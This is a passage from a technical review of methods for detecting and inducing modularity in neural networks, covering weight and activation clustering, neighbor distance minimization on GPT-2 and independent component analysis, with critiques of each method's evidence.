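In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) tested whether such clusters do anything distinctive. They built one graph from the weights and another from activity, in which each edge is the squared rank correlation between two neurons' activations. Within each layer, they compared every cluster with 19 random groups of the same size. They counted a cluster as important if silencing it lowered accuracy more than silencing a random group did.

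Both kinds of graph produced a larger number of highly important clusters than chance would. The summary statistic averages 0.98 for random groups and rises when many clusters rank near the top in importance. For VGG-16, an ImageNet network, clustering the whole network at once gave 2.54 with weights and 1.89 with correlations. But a few very important clusters can raise this statistic even if the typical cluster is unremarkable. In a smaller network of the same family, silencing a weight-based cluster did less damage on average than silencing a random group.

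The clusters also didn't specialise in particular classes of image. If a cluster handled only cats, silencing it should hurt accuracy on cats much more than on other classes. In every condition, the damage was on average spread more evenly across classes for real clusters than for random groups. Hod and colleagues also generated an image to excite a whole cluster at once and measured how strongly it responded. The clusters did better on this test, which suggests that neurons in a cluster often detect related visual features. For clusters based on correlations, the test is partly circular, since neurons that already fire together should be easier to excite with one image.

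Hod and colleagues concluded that all their partitioning methods gave similar results and were surprised that weights alone did so well. However, methods can get similar scores without finding the same clusters.

### What the weights leave out

The weight graph leaves out biases and doesn't show which neurons become active. A ReLU neuron with large incoming weights but a very negative bias may output zero on every input in the dataset. It still has strong edges, although removing it would change nothing. Connections can also cancel. If two neurons always have equal activations and feed a third through weights of 5 and −5, the graph has two strong edges, but their contributions always sum to zero.

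Two networks that compute the same function can have different weight graphs. For example, multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 doesn't change the network's outputs. But it makes the neuron's incoming edges 100 times stronger relative to its outgoing ones, so the best partition may put the neuron in a different module.

*Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) starts from this freedom to change parameters without changing outputs, which it calls degeneracy. Singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of models with this freedom, predicts that training favours more degenerate solutions, which occupy more of the parameter space. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that modular networks should tend to be more degenerate.

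The argument depends on whether making one change that leaves the loss the same can rule out making another. Suppose the loss is w₁²w₂² and both parameters are 0. Changing either parameter alone leaves the loss at 0, but changing both raises it. This can't happen between parameters in two modules that don't interact, because the loss is then a sum of one term for each module. A change that leaves one module's term the same will do so whatever changes are made in the other module.

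Now suppose module 1 sends a few activations to module 2. A change inside module 1 is sure not to interfere with changes in module 2 only if it leaves those activations as they were. Each connection therefore costs some freedom, and the cost depends on its strength. If one tolerates a rise of ε in the loss, a connection with weight w between √ε and 1 costs an amount proportional to

1 − 2 log w / log ε.

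The penalty is zero at w = √ε, and weaker connections count as absent. If ε = 10⁻⁶, the threshold is 0.001. A connection of strength 1 then has a penalty of 1, one of strength 0.1 has a penalty of two thirds, and one of strength 0.01 has a penalty of one third. Three connections of strength 0.01 therefore have the same total penalty as one of strength 1, whereas in the n-cut they would count as 0.03. The best partition minimises the total penalty of connections between modules, so a single strong connection between modules is better than many weak ones.

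The derivation is heuristic. It assumes that each connection imposes an independent constraint and keeps the weights between modules fixed while counting degrees of freedom. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that they can't conclude that modular networks are reliably more degenerate overall. Choosing ε is an open problem, and the metric needs a separate rule against the trivial partition.

They propose applying it to a transformed version of the network instead of its raw weights. This transformation, the interaction basis, picks new directions in each layer's activation space so that reparameterisations like the factor of 10 above no longer matter. In a follow-up, a variant of this basis gave sparse and modular representations of toy models but was much less useful on language models.

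### Grouping by response or by effect

Activity-based methods avoid some of these problems because a silent neuron has no activity to correlate. But neurons can be similar in what drives them or in what effects they have. *Clustering units in neural networks* (Lange, Rolnick and Kording, 2022) calls these upstream and downstream similarity, and compares four measures.

- Covariance (upstream) measures how much two units' activations rise and fall together across inputs.
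- Input sensitivity (upstream) measures whether small changes to the same pixels affect both units.
- Output sensitivity (downstream) measures whether small changes to the two units affect the same outputs.
- The loss Hessian (downstream) measures how much the effect of one unit on the loss depends on the other unit's activation.

They clustered the units in 249 small digit classifiers with two hidden layers of 64 units by maximising Q, using each measure with and without normalisation. Upstream measures largely produced similar groupings, and so did downstream measures, but there was little agreement between the two families. Training narrowed this gap slightly.

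For example, two units that both detect a loop at the top of a digit respond to the same images, even if one feeds only the output for 8 and the other feeds only the output for 9. A unit that detects a 7 with a crossbar and another that detects a 7 without one respond to different images, but if both feed only the output for 7, they have the same effect.

Total correlation is an upstream measure, since it depends only on how activations vary across inputs. In the first example, it would put the two loop detectors in one module, although they contribute to different answers. Lange and colleagues' results show that we can't assume agreement, but not how large the disagreement is in a language model, because they studied only small networks on one simple task.

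Dropout also surprised them. It raised Q more than any other form of regularisation they tried, although they had expected it to lower Q by spreading each function over many units. The number of clusters barely changed, but the units within each cluster became near-copies of one another, presumably because a copy could replace a unit that dropout silenced. A higher Q can therefore reflect duplicated units without functions being more clearly divided between clusters.

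Kerby, White and Moon (2024), in *Exploring higher-order neural network node interactions with total correlation*, found a similar effect with total correlation. They trained pairs of digit classifiers from the same initial weights, one with dropout and one without. In the second of two hidden layers, their method could explain a total correlation of 51.9 without dropout and 98.1 with it. In the first layer, the figure was slightly lower with dropout. The increase in the second layer fits the earlier example of twenty copied coin flips, which have a high total correlation only because they repeat the same bit.

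Q also depends on the baseline it uses for chance. Random pairing is a natural baseline for a graph of connections, but Lange and colleagues doubt that it suits similarities between units. Their measures also compare units two at a time, so they can miss dependence like that in the XOR example.

### Splitting neurons and inputs together

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, search simultaneously for groups of neurons and the inputs that activate them. Earlier work often chose the topics in advance and looked for neurons that responded to each, which gave heavily overlapping sets. Yu and colleagues' method finds the topics as well as the neurons.

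They run M text samples through a model and build a table with a row for each of its N neurons and a column for each sample. Each entry is the size of the neuron's activation, averaged over the sample's tokens. They standardise each neuron's values across samples so that neurons with large outputs don't dominate. They then divide the neurons and samples into K modules, with each neuron and each sample in exactly one module. Module k consists of a set of neurons Uₖ and a set of samples Sₖ.

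The objective multiplies two quantities. The first is the mean activation inside modules:

ξ = (sum of the entries whose neuron and sample share a module) / (number of such entries).

Maximising ξ alone tends to give one huge module and many tiny ones, so they multiply it by a balance score, the harmonic mean of the module sizes:

B = K / Σₖ [1 / (|Uₖ| × |Sₖ|)].

The harmonic mean is sensitive to small values, so one tiny module lowers the score a lot. For example, suppose neurons 1 and 2 have activation 1 on samples 1 and 2 and −1 on samples 3 and 4, while neurons 3 and 4 have the opposite activations. The obvious split into two modules has ξ = 1 and B = 4, so the objective is 4. Putting neuron 1 and sample 1 in their own module gives ξ = 0.2 and B = 1.8, so the objective is 0.36.

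Their algorithm alternates between neurons and samples:

1. Start from a rough partition, for instance one from k-means clustering.
2. Keep the samples where they are and go through the neurons one by one, moving each to the module that gives the highest objective. Each move takes effect before the next neuron's turn.
3. Keep the neurons where they are and do the same for the samples.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a full pass moves nothing.

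No move lowers the objective, but the result may be only a local optimum that depends on the starting partition.

Yu and colleagues applied this method to three Qwen2.5 language models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and compared it with five standard clustering algorithms. On the 7-billion-parameter model with 10 modules, it reached an objective of 25.2 million, against 16.9 million for the best alternative. The other algorithms weren't trying to maximise this objective, so the result shows that the search works but not that its modules are better. The objective also can't determine how many modules (K) to use, because modules shrink as K grows, which lowers B. On the same model, the score fell from 64.6 million with 5 modules to 9.0 million with 20.

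A more independent test used the samples' category labels, such as maths or translation, which the algorithm never saw. Yu and colleagues averaged each sample's activations within each of the K modules, then trained a linear classifier to predict the category from those K averages. The results below are accuracies with logistic regression on the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Number of modules | Yu and colleagues' method | Best alternative |
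| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 60.0% | 52.5% |
| 10 | 75.4% | 73.4% |
| 15 | 82.4% | 79.1% |
| 20 | 81.8% | 79.9% |

The modules carry more information about topic, but with 10 or more modules, their advantage over ordinary clustering is only 2 to 3 percentage points.

The modules also look sensible. Splitting the 3-billion-parameter model into 20 modules instead of 10 replaced a module for algorithmic programming with narrower ones, including one for code analysis and debugging. It also divided writing into creative, formal and professional writing. The module names come from language models' summaries of strongly activating samples.

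"Decoupled" is a strong word for the modules this method finds. They don't overlap because the method forbids it, and the objective doesn't measure how much one module passes to another. Yu and colleagues also show a heatmap in which each group of neurons is most active on its own samples, but the algorithm selects for that pattern and would produce a weaker version of it even from random noise. Neither the objective nor the classifier tests whether removing the programming neurons would harm programming but not writing.

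### Finding groups with information theory

Kerby and colleagues' method, Local CorEx, uses total correlation directly, so it can measure dependence among more than two neurons at once. It searches for a few hidden factors Z that account for the dependence among the neurons X. The total correlation that Z explains is TC(X) − TC(X | Z), where the second term is what remains once Z is known. In the earlier network with two copies of bit a and two of bit b, the factors a and b explain all 2 bits of total correlation. The version they applied to networks uses linear factors. It favours solutions in which the factors are independent of each other and each neuron is tied mainly to one factor.

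The dependence between neurons varies across the data, so pooling all the inputs can obscure it. Local CorEx therefore groups similar inputs first, then looks for factors within each group.

On a digit classifier, Kerby and colleagues took a group of test images of 4s and 9s and found the 50 neurons in the first hidden layer that shared the most information with the leading factor. Deleting these neurons, a quarter of the layer, sharply lowered accuracy on groups containing 4s and 9s and barely affected almost all the others. Other factors gave less clear results. Deleting the neurons tied to the second factor also harmed groups of 6s, and in the second hidden layer, deleting the second factor's neurons had little effect on any group.

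This is some of the better evidence that statistical groups can match functions, but Kerby and colleagues made a match easier to find by including the classifier's output scores among the variables, so the leading factor was already associated with the score for 4. They measured damage only against the intact network, whereas Hod and colleagues also compared each cluster with random groups of the same size. Picking the top neurons for each factor also gives groups that can overlap, so the method doesn't partition the network.

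Hintze and Adami (2023), in *Detecting Information Relays in Deep Neural Networks*, combine the upstream and downstream views. They ask how much information about the correct label passes through a particular set of hidden neurons to the network's answer. They divide the hidden layer into a candidate set R and the remaining neurons, and define relay information as the information that the label, the answer and R all share, given the state of the remaining neurons. In a network with one hidden layer, the label can affect the answer only through that layer, so this simplifies to

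relay information = I(label; answer | remaining neurons).

The relay information of R is zero if the neurons outside R account for all the information the network's answer gives about the label. It is log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits if R is the whole layer and the network classifies ten equally common digits perfectly. The algorithm starts with the whole layer in R and repeatedly removes the neuron whose removal reduces the relay information least.

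Hintze and Adami, unusually, tested relay information on a network whose correct modules were known. They trained ten small networks, each with two hidden neurons and each to recognise one digit, and joined them into a network with 20 hidden neurons without further training. The correct modules were therefore the ten original pairs. Relay information identified the neurons responsible for each digit. In an ordinary network of the same size, the information was "smeared" over many neurons.

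Redundancy can make the result of the search arbitrary. Suppose one set of three neurons carries all the relevant information and a separate set of two carries it too. Removing any one of the five loses no information, so the algorithm has no basis for choosing between the sets and may end up with either. Hintze and Adami didn't expect redundant sets to be common, but Lange and colleagues' results suggest that dropout routinely produces them.

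### Training networks to be modular

If ordinary networks are entangled, one option is to train them not to be. Filan and colleagues tried this by adding a penalty that pushes the small eigenvalues of the graph's matrix towards zero. These eigenvalues are near zero when the graph almost separates into disconnected pieces. The table shows averages over ten small digit classifiers in each condition.

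| Network | n-cut | Test accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ordinary | 10.02 | 95.7% |
| with penalty | 8.93 | 95.9% |
| pruned | 7.11 | 93.4% |
| pruned, with penalty | 5.51 | 89.6% |

The error rate of the pruned networks rose from 6.6% to 10.4%, though the paper describes the loss of accuracy as small. The unpruned networks lost no accuracy, but most of their gain in clusterability came from the distribution of the weights rather than their arrangement, since the shuffled versions had an even lower average n-cut of 8.14. Strengthening the weights inside randomly chosen groups before training takes less computation. It made fully connected networks more clusterable with no loss of accuracy, but had much less effect on convolutional ones.

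Inspired by the brain, Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, gave each neuron a position and penalised long connections. Standard training treats the neurons in a layer as interchangeable, so nothing encourages related neurons to sit together. Their method produced visibly modular networks on many simple tasks, but it has to swap neurons' positions periodically, which Golechha and colleagues point out takes a lot of computation. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) extends the distance penalty to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards, and adds ways to find and describe the resulting modules.

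Penalising statistical dependence between modules is another option, but it is harder to train on. Gradient descent needs a score that changes smoothly with the weights, and Golechha and colleagues rejected existing measures based on conditional entropy because they don't. Lange and colleagues also expect problems with training on Q, because activity and cluster assignments would reinforce each other and preserve whatever clusters happened to form first.

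Golechha and colleagues assigned neurons to four arbitrary clusters and rewarded the network for keeping its squared weight inside them. A one-layer transformer trained this way learned modular addition perfectly with every component fully split into clusters. They also fine-tuned the language models GPT-2, Pythia and Gemma with this method. The modular Gemma did worse than the ordinary one on chemistry questions.

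Cutting the weights between clusters didn't make the clusters more specialised than those in ordinary networks. In an image classifier, some clusters were necessary and sufficient for particular classes, such as trucks, but clusters in a network trained without the penalty specialised too. With or without the penalty, Gemma's clusters didn't specialise in particular kinds of chemistry problem, and a single cluster in GPT-2 or Pythia usually couldn't make a correct prediction alone. The split did make the circuits behind individual classes smaller in the image classifier, which leaves researchers less to search through.

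## Can a rotation reveal independent subspaces?

Most of the methods in the last section sort whole neurons into groups, so they can't find modules that share neurons. The earlier pair of neurons with activations p + q and p − q is the simplest case. Rotating the plane of their activations by 45 degrees separates shape from position, which neither neuron does alone. A language model's residual stream has hundreds or thousands of dimensions. If it keeps different kinds of information in different subspaces, the right rotation would give each subspace its own set of coordinates. The hard part is finding that rotation without knowing what the subspaces contain.

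### Why might modules be subspaces?

Huang and Hahn start from superposition, which causes little interference when the features that share dimensions are rarely active together. Features that are often active together would interfere more, so training should push their directions apart. Many features come in groups whose members exclude one another. If the previous token is "the", it can't also be "cat", and if the subject of a sentence is Alice, it can't be Bob. Each group acts like a variable in a program, which holds one value at a time. Ideally, the network would superpose features within a group and keep different groups orthogonal to each other.

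Huang and Hahn tested this on a toy network trained to compress 40 features into 12 dimensions and reconstruct them. The features formed two groups of 20. Each group was inactive on a quarter of the inputs and had one randomly chosen active feature on the rest. After training, features from different groups had orthogonal directions, while those in the same group overlapped. Each group took up five dimensions. When groups separate this way, there is a correct partition to find, but the separation is weaker when groups are mostly inactive or dimensions are scarce.

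*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) similarly predicts that if the process that generates the data has several conditionally independent factors, a transformer should represent each factor in its own orthogonal subspace.

### Neighbor distance minimization

Huang and Hahn's method, neighbor distance minimization (NDM), uses only a network's activations. They illustrate why it should work with a three-dimensional example. Three features lie in the horizontal plane, two lie along the vertical axis, and every activation is the sum of one feature from each group. The points fall on three lines when seen from above but spread over a plane when seen from the side. Points on a line are much closer to their neighbours. With 10,000 random points, the average distance to the nearest neighbour is about 0.00005 on a line of length 1 and 0.005 in a square of side 1. Short distances within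 a block of coordinates therefore suggest that the block contains one group rather than a mixture.

The method works as follows, with the settings that worked best on GPT-2 Small, a language model with a 768-dimensional residual stream:

1. Multiply every activation vector by an orthogonal matrix R, which can rotate and reflect the space but not stretch it. R starts as the identity matrix, which changes nothing.
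2. Cut the resulting coordinates into blocks, initially 24 blocks of 32.
3. For each activation and each block, search about 410,000 other activations for the one that is closest within that block. The nearest neighbour can differ from block to block.
4. Use gradient descent to adjust R so that these distances shrink. The quantity to minimise is the average distance in each block, summed over blocks.
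5. After 20,000 steps, start estimating the mutual information between every pair of blocks at regular intervals, using the KSG estimator. Divide each estimate by the pair's combined dimension and merge pairs that score above 0.04. From then on, the neighbour search treats a merged pair as one block.
6. Stop when no pair is above the threshold.

The threshold allows blocks to count as separate modules even when they share a lot of information. If the estimates are in nats, as in the standard formula, two blocks of 32 dimensions can share up to 0.04 × 64 = 2.56 nats, or 3.7 bits, and two blocks of 128 dimensions can share almost 15 bits.

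### Does this lower total correlation?

Huang and Hahn's second justification doesn't depend on groups of mutually exclusive features. Since a rotation leaves the joint entropy unchanged, lowering the block entropies lowers the between-module total correlation by the same amount. Nearest-neighbour distances come in through the Kozachenko–Leonenko estimator. For a block s with dimension dₛ, it gives

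Ĥₛ = constant + (dₛ/N) Σₙ log εₛ(n),

where εₛ(n) is twice the distance from activation n to its neighbour in that block. The objective that follows from this argument is the sum of these terms over all blocks. NDM's actual objective is

(1/N) Σₛ Σₙ distanceₛ(n).

The logarithm and the weight dₛ are both missing. Huang and Hahn call this interpretation heuristic. They say that including the logarithm didn't help in preliminary experiments, but their version of the entropy formula also omits the dimension, which Kraskov and colleagues include.

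Both omissions can make the objective move in the wrong direction. The table shows two hypothetical changes to R, each affecting two blocks, assuming for simplicity that all distances within a block are equal.

| Change in neighbour distances | Sum of distances | Sum of log₂ distances | Sum of entropies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32 dimensions: 10 → 9.5; 32 dimensions: 1 → 1.2 | −0.3 | +0.19 | +6.0 bits |
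| 32 dimensions: 10 → 8; 128 dimensions: 10 → 11 | −1 | −0.18 | +7.3 bits |

NDM would accept both changes, although both raise the total correlation. In the first row, the block with larger distances dominates the sum, which restoring the logarithm fixes. The logarithm doesn't fix the second row, because a 10% increase in distance adds four times as much entropy in 128 dimensions as in 32. The dimension weight makes no difference while all blocks are the same size, but it matters once some merge. The first problem is also realistic, since the variance of the final 32-dimensional blocks in one layer of GPT-2 Small differed by a factor of 16, which suggests that typical distances differed by a factor of about 4.

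The shortcut sometimes gives the right rotation. Suppose we split a two-dimensional Gaussian into single coordinates with standard deviations a and b. Neighbour distances are proportional to a and b, so NDM minimises a + b, while the entropy argument implies minimising log a + log b, or equivalently ab. Since (a + b)² = a² + b² + 2ab and a rotation leaves a² + b² unchanged, the same rotation minimises both.

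Leaving out the logarithm also makes little difference within a single large block. For large samples, the average neighbour distance in d dimensions depends on the Rényi entropy of order 1 − 1/d. Rényi entropy equals ordinary entropy at order 1, and for 32 dimensions the order is about 0.97. Most of the problem therefore comes from adding up different blocks.

The logarithm would also bring back the earlier problem of neighbours at distance zero, because many activations are identical in the block of a feature group that is often inactive.

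The more convincing evidence is that, after training, estimated mutual information between pairs of blocks was significantly lower than between blocks of the same sizes cut from GPT-2's original coordinates. Reducing this dependence is what the method is supposed to do, though the result doesn't rule out dependence among three or more blocks. Huang and Hahn also tried minimising a neural estimate of mutual information directly, which should have been more principled, but it produced no significant decrease.

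### Recovering known groups

Huang and Hahn tested NDM on four toy networks whose feature groups were known, starting from blocks of two dimensions. In the network described above, it found two blocks of six dimensions, each responding to only one feature group. In a network with four groups, the normalised mutual information was 0.55 and 0.49 between the two pairs of blocks that shared a group, and below 0.03 for every other pair, so it was easy to decide which to merge. In the two largest networks, which had 160 features in two groups and 400 features in four groups, the results were close to the true partition but imperfect, mostly because R stopped improving before it had fully separated the groups.

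When progress stalled in these runs, Huang and Hahn randomly remixed pairs of blocks with large distances. They also found that each activation's neighbour had to come from a set of only three points, and they don't know why. The nearest of three random points is a very poor guide to local density, so the entropy argument can't explain why NDM works so well in this setting. The geometric argument, that the points lie on a few lines, is a better candidate.

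### Five tests on GPT-2 Small

Nobody knows the true partition of a language model, so Huang and Hahn tested NDM on two behaviours of GPT-2 Small that earlier researchers had traced. In the first, the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In the second, it completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. The earlier work had shown which information passes through the residual stream at which layer. If NDM's blocks correspond to the model's variables, each piece of information should be in one block.

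To test this, Huang and Hahn changed one piece of information in the prompt, for instance by swapping the two names, and patched one block at a time with its activation on the altered prompt. They then used the Gini coefficient to measure how unevenly the effects were spread over blocks. It is 0 if all blocks have the same effect and close to 1 if a single block accounts for the whole effect.

One huge block would score well simply because it contains everything, so they also computed the coefficient after dividing each effect by the block's dimension, and again after dividing by its variance. The table shows the average of the three versions. They consider a score above 0.6 good.

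| Information (layer, counting from 0) | NDM | Clustered features | Random rotation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Previous token (4) | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| Position of the repeated name (6) | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.23 |
| Position of the repeated name (8) | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| The repeated name (8) | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| Starting year (9) | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| Mean | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.21 |

The clustered features come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild each activation vector from a few directions in a large learned set. Huang and Hahn grouped similar directions and turned each group into a subspace. Blocks of the model's original coordinates scored 0.21, no better than a random rotation. The best version of principal component analysis, which picks the directions of greatest variance, scored 0.38.

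In the starting-year test, patching one 64-dimensional block lowered the probability of a valid answer by 30 percentage points, while patching the next most important block lowered it by 5. However, NDM doesn't always lead. Without any normalisation, the clustered features scored higher on both layer 8 tests, by 0.73 to 0.63 and 0.74 to 0.50.

The mean of 0.71 is also somewhat inflated, because Huang and Hahn chose the best of 24 combinations of settings on these same five tests. The combinations scored between 0.52 and 0.71. They chose the settings for the clustered features the same way, so the comparison is reasonably fair. Collecting activations on OpenWebText, which resembles GPT-2's training data, instead of the more varied MiniPile dataset lowered the score from 0.71 to 0.61, so the partition depends on the dataset as well as the model.

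A high score shows that one piece of information is mostly in one block, but not that the block contains nothing else. To see what the blocks contained, Huang and Hahn looked for inputs that produced similar activations within a block. Of the 11 blocks at layer 4, one tracked the previous token, one the position in the text, one the topic and one whether the current token was a repeat. Five others encoded the last few words in slightly different ways, so they don't look like separate variables.

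They couldn't interpret the remaining two. These blocks may still be important, since a similar-looking one at layer 8 had the largest effect in the third test.

### Recalled and in-context knowledge

Huang and Hahn also applied NDM to one layer each of two larger models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B. Their prompts contained the statement that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, followed by the incomplete sentence "Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in". The model can complete it by copying "Literature" from the prompt or recalling "Physics" from training. Replacing both mentions of Planck with an invented name should prevent recall but not copying. Replacing only the first mention should prevent copying, because the name in the incomplete sentence no longer matches an earlier one.

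Qwen normally copied about 60% of the time. When Huang and Hahn patched a 256-dimensional block with activations from the prompts that disable recall, Qwen copied every time. Patching the same block with activations from the prompts that disable copying left the rate of recalled answers unchanged. Another block, with 64 dimensions, affected only copying. Some of Gemma's blocks were similarly selective. With random rotations and principal components, blocks that affected one kind of answer tended to affect the other too.

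This comes close to a double dissociation, and Huang and Hahn did not specify which two kinds of knowledge the method should separate. But they again chose the best of several settings, and the circuits in these models are unknown. The blocks may carry signals that help route the knowledge, such as the fact that a name has appeared before, rather than the knowledge itself.

### What the method can't find

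NDM merges blocks but never splits them, so it can't isolate a subspace smaller than its starting blocks, which had 32 dimensions for GPT-2, 64 for Qwen and 72 for Gemma. A variable with few possible values, such as sentiment, probably needs far fewer dimensions. The method also assumes that the subspaces worth finding are orthogonal, and it may merge variables that researchers want to keep apart. Huang and Hahn avoided testing whether it separates a city's country from its continent, because the two share so much information that NDM might well put them in one block.

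Using the same rotation for every input is another assumption. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) cites evidence that activations span many directions overall but vary along only a few in any one neighbourhood. It therefore models activation space as a collection of local regions, each with its own low-dimensional subspace.

### Independent component analysis

If every block has just one dimension, the search for independent blocks becomes independent component analysis (ICA), a much older method. ICA first centres and whitens the data, so that all coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance 1, and then only has to choose a rotation. Because whitening can stretch the space, the final directions needn't be orthogonal in the original space, whereas NDM requires orthogonal directions.

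The best rotation makes the coordinates as non-Gaussian as possible. Among all distributions with variance 1, the Gaussian has the highest entropy, 2.05 bits. If coordinate i falls short of this by Jᵢ bits, the total correlation of d coordinates is

TC = 2.05d − Σᵢ Jᵢ − joint entropy.

A rotation can change only the middle term, so every bit of added non-Gaussianity removes a bit of total correlation.

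For example, let u and v be independent and uniformly distributed with variance 1, so that the data fill a square. Each has an entropy of 1.79 bits. Rotating the square by 45 degrees gives two coordinates with triangular distributions, which are closer to Gaussian and have an entropy of 2.01 bits each. These coordinates are still uncorrelated but have 0.44 bits of mutual information, which ICA removes by rotating back. If u and v were Gaussian, the data would form a round cloud and every rotation would give independent coordinates, so ICA could not recover u and v.

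Practical ICA algorithms replace entropy with simpler measures of non-Gaussianity, and they return an answer even if no rotation makes the coordinates independent. Kraskov and colleagues proposed using their estimator to check whether the outputs are independent. In *MIC*, Kraskov and Grassberger (2008) then grouped the outputs that still depended on each other. They reconstructed the separate signals of the mother and the fetus from recordings of a pregnant woman's heartbeat. NDM also merges blocks that depend on each other, but it does so while it is still adjusting the rotation.

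In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) argue that researchers have underestimated ICA for language models partly because standard software often fails on their activations. A few tokens have extremely long activation vectors, and a few components never stabilise, so the software rejects the whole layer. Liu and Han scaled every activation vector to length 1 and accepted a layer once 95% of its components had stabilised. This raised the number of usable layers in GPT-2 Small from 2 to 10 out of 12. If a layer still failed, they halved the number of components and tried again.

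They then sampled 50 components from each of three models and tried to describe what activated each one. They labeled 142 of the 150 and were highly confident about 127. A second expert tested those 127 labels with new prompts, some meant to activate the component and some meant not to. The tests supported 121 labels and partly supported the other 6. Many components responded to a word or short phrase, such as "after". Others were broader, including one for discussions of video games and one for repeated section headings.

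The components also helped predict a text's category, such as whether a news article was about world affairs. A classifier that used only a few of them did about as well as one using sparse autoencoder features, and better than one using principal components. When Liu and Han removed a small or moderate number of components tied to one category, the gap between the harm to that category's classifier and the harm to the others was larger than when they removed sparse autoencoder features. These classifiers take the model's activations as input but aren't part of the model, so the result doesn't show that the model itself relies on the same components.

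Interpretable components aren't necessarily independent. Liu and Han measured how non-Gaussian their components were, which ICA already maximises, but not how much they depended on one another. In one of their examples, the word "bank" activated separate components for finance, investment and departments, which are unlikely to vary independently. Someone looking for modules would still have to group dependent components, as Kraskov and Grassberger did with heartbeats. ICA also returns at most one component per dimension, so it can't list all the features of a network that represents more features than dimensions in superposition.

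### When no rotation helps

Some features may need several dimensions however one rotates them. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, developed a test for this. They call a multi-dimensional feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits its coordinates into two parts, a and b, that meet at least one of two conditions:

- The parts are independent, so that p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). The latitude and longitude of places might be an example.
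- The feature is a mixture of parts that are never active at the same time, as might be true of dog breeds if each has its own direction.

If no rotation and shift does either, the feature is irreducible. Real data rarely meet these conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues turned them into two scores. The separability index is the lowest mutual information between a and b over all rotations. For two-dimensional features, they try 1,000 angles and estimate the mutual information at each by sorting the points into a 40 × 40 grid. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit in a narrow band around a line. An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index.

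For example, suppose the seven days of the week are equally common and sit at the corners of a regular heptagon. At almost every angle, one coordinate is enough to identify the day, so the two coordinates share log₂ 7 = 2.8 bits. Even at the best angles, where three pairs of days line up, the coordinates share 1.95 bits. No line passes through more than two corners, so the mixture index is about 2/7, or 29%. Three mutually exclusive features at the corners of a triangle are also inseparable, with at least 0.92 bits shared at every angle, but a line through two corners contains 67% of the points. The mixture index is therefore needed to distinguish a circle from a few separate features.

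Engels and colleagues looked for candidates by grouping the directions of a sparse autoencoder for GPT-2 into 1,000 clusters and scoring two-dimensional slices of each. The circles they had already spotted by eye for days, months and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. Months fell to 105th under another reasonable way of combining the two scores. The binning grid also inflates the scores of rarely active clusters, because it adds more false mutual information when there are fewer points (about 0.1 bits with 10,000 points, by the earlier formula).

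Huang and Hahn regard each of their feature groups as one irreducible feature in this sense, but the two definitions conflict. Their groups consist of mutually exclusive features, which is almost exactly the example Engels and colleagues give of a mixture, and they class mixtures as reducible. Mutually exclusive features are strongly dependent, because when one is active, the others aren't. Total correlation therefore favours keeping them in one module, while the irreducibility test would split them up.

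Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions are "purely statistical", so they ran separate experiments to see whether models use the circles. They asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as what day comes two days after Monday. They then moved the activation to another day's place on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. This changed the answer almost as much as patching the entire layer. GPT-2 has circles too, but it got only 8 of the 49 weekday questions right.

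## When do shared inputs make separate parts look dependent?

Suppose a network outputs the number of ducks and the number of shadows in each photograph. One group of neurons counts the ducks, another counts the shadows, and neither passes anything to the other, so the network is perfectly modular. But ducks cast shadows, so photographs with more ducks tend to have more shadows, and the activations of the two groups are correlated. This correlation counts as evidence that the two groups belong together if we measure total correlation, cluster by correlation or search for independent subspaces.

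Suppose each photograph has at most one duck and one shadow. Half of the photographs have a duck, half have a shadow, and 90% have either both or neither. If one group outputs 1 for a duck, the other outputs 1 for a shadow, and each outputs 0 otherwise, the two outputs share 0.53 bits of information. Rotating the two outputs by 45 degrees gives coordinates proportional to their sum and difference, which share only 0.47 bits. Minimising dependence would therefore favour the rotated coordinates, even though each mixes ducks with shadows. Trained networks may not keep correlated variables apart, but even when they do, measures of dependence can fail to show it.

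### Why doesn't conditioning on the input help?

Conditioning on a coin flip removed the dependence between two copies of it. Conditioning on the photograph correctly removes the dependence between the ducks and shadows too, but it would do the same for any two parts of a deterministic network, even if one were computed entirely from the other. To see why, let A be the input, and let B and C be the activations of the two parts. A trained network is normally deterministic, so A fixes both B and C. The conditional entropies H(B | A), H(C | A) and H(B, C | A) are therefore all 0, which makes I(B; C | A) = 0.

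For example, suppose the input A is 3, 6 or 9 with equal probability. Part B divides A by three, and part C adds the result to A. When A is 6, B outputs 2 and C outputs 8. C uses B's output, because if a fault made B output 3 instead, C would output 9. But the conditional mutual information between B's and C's outputs given A is 0, because A determines both.

If we rewire the network so that C ignores B and multiplies A by 4/3, both parts still output the same numbers as before on every input. No statistic calculated from their recorded activations can distinguish the two networks, no matter how many samples it uses or what it conditions on.

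Conditioning on less than the whole input, such as whether the sun is out, avoids the automatic zero, but it requires researchers to know every factor the two parts share. They could also change the data, for instance by generating photographs in which ducks and shadows vary independently. *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025) does something related for networks that compress and regenerate data. Its modularity measure correlates components' responses to interventions on one underlying factor at a time, instead of their ordinary activations. New photographs would solve the problem with the ducks, but new inputs can't distinguish the two wirings above, because both compute the same function.

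### Breaking the link to the input

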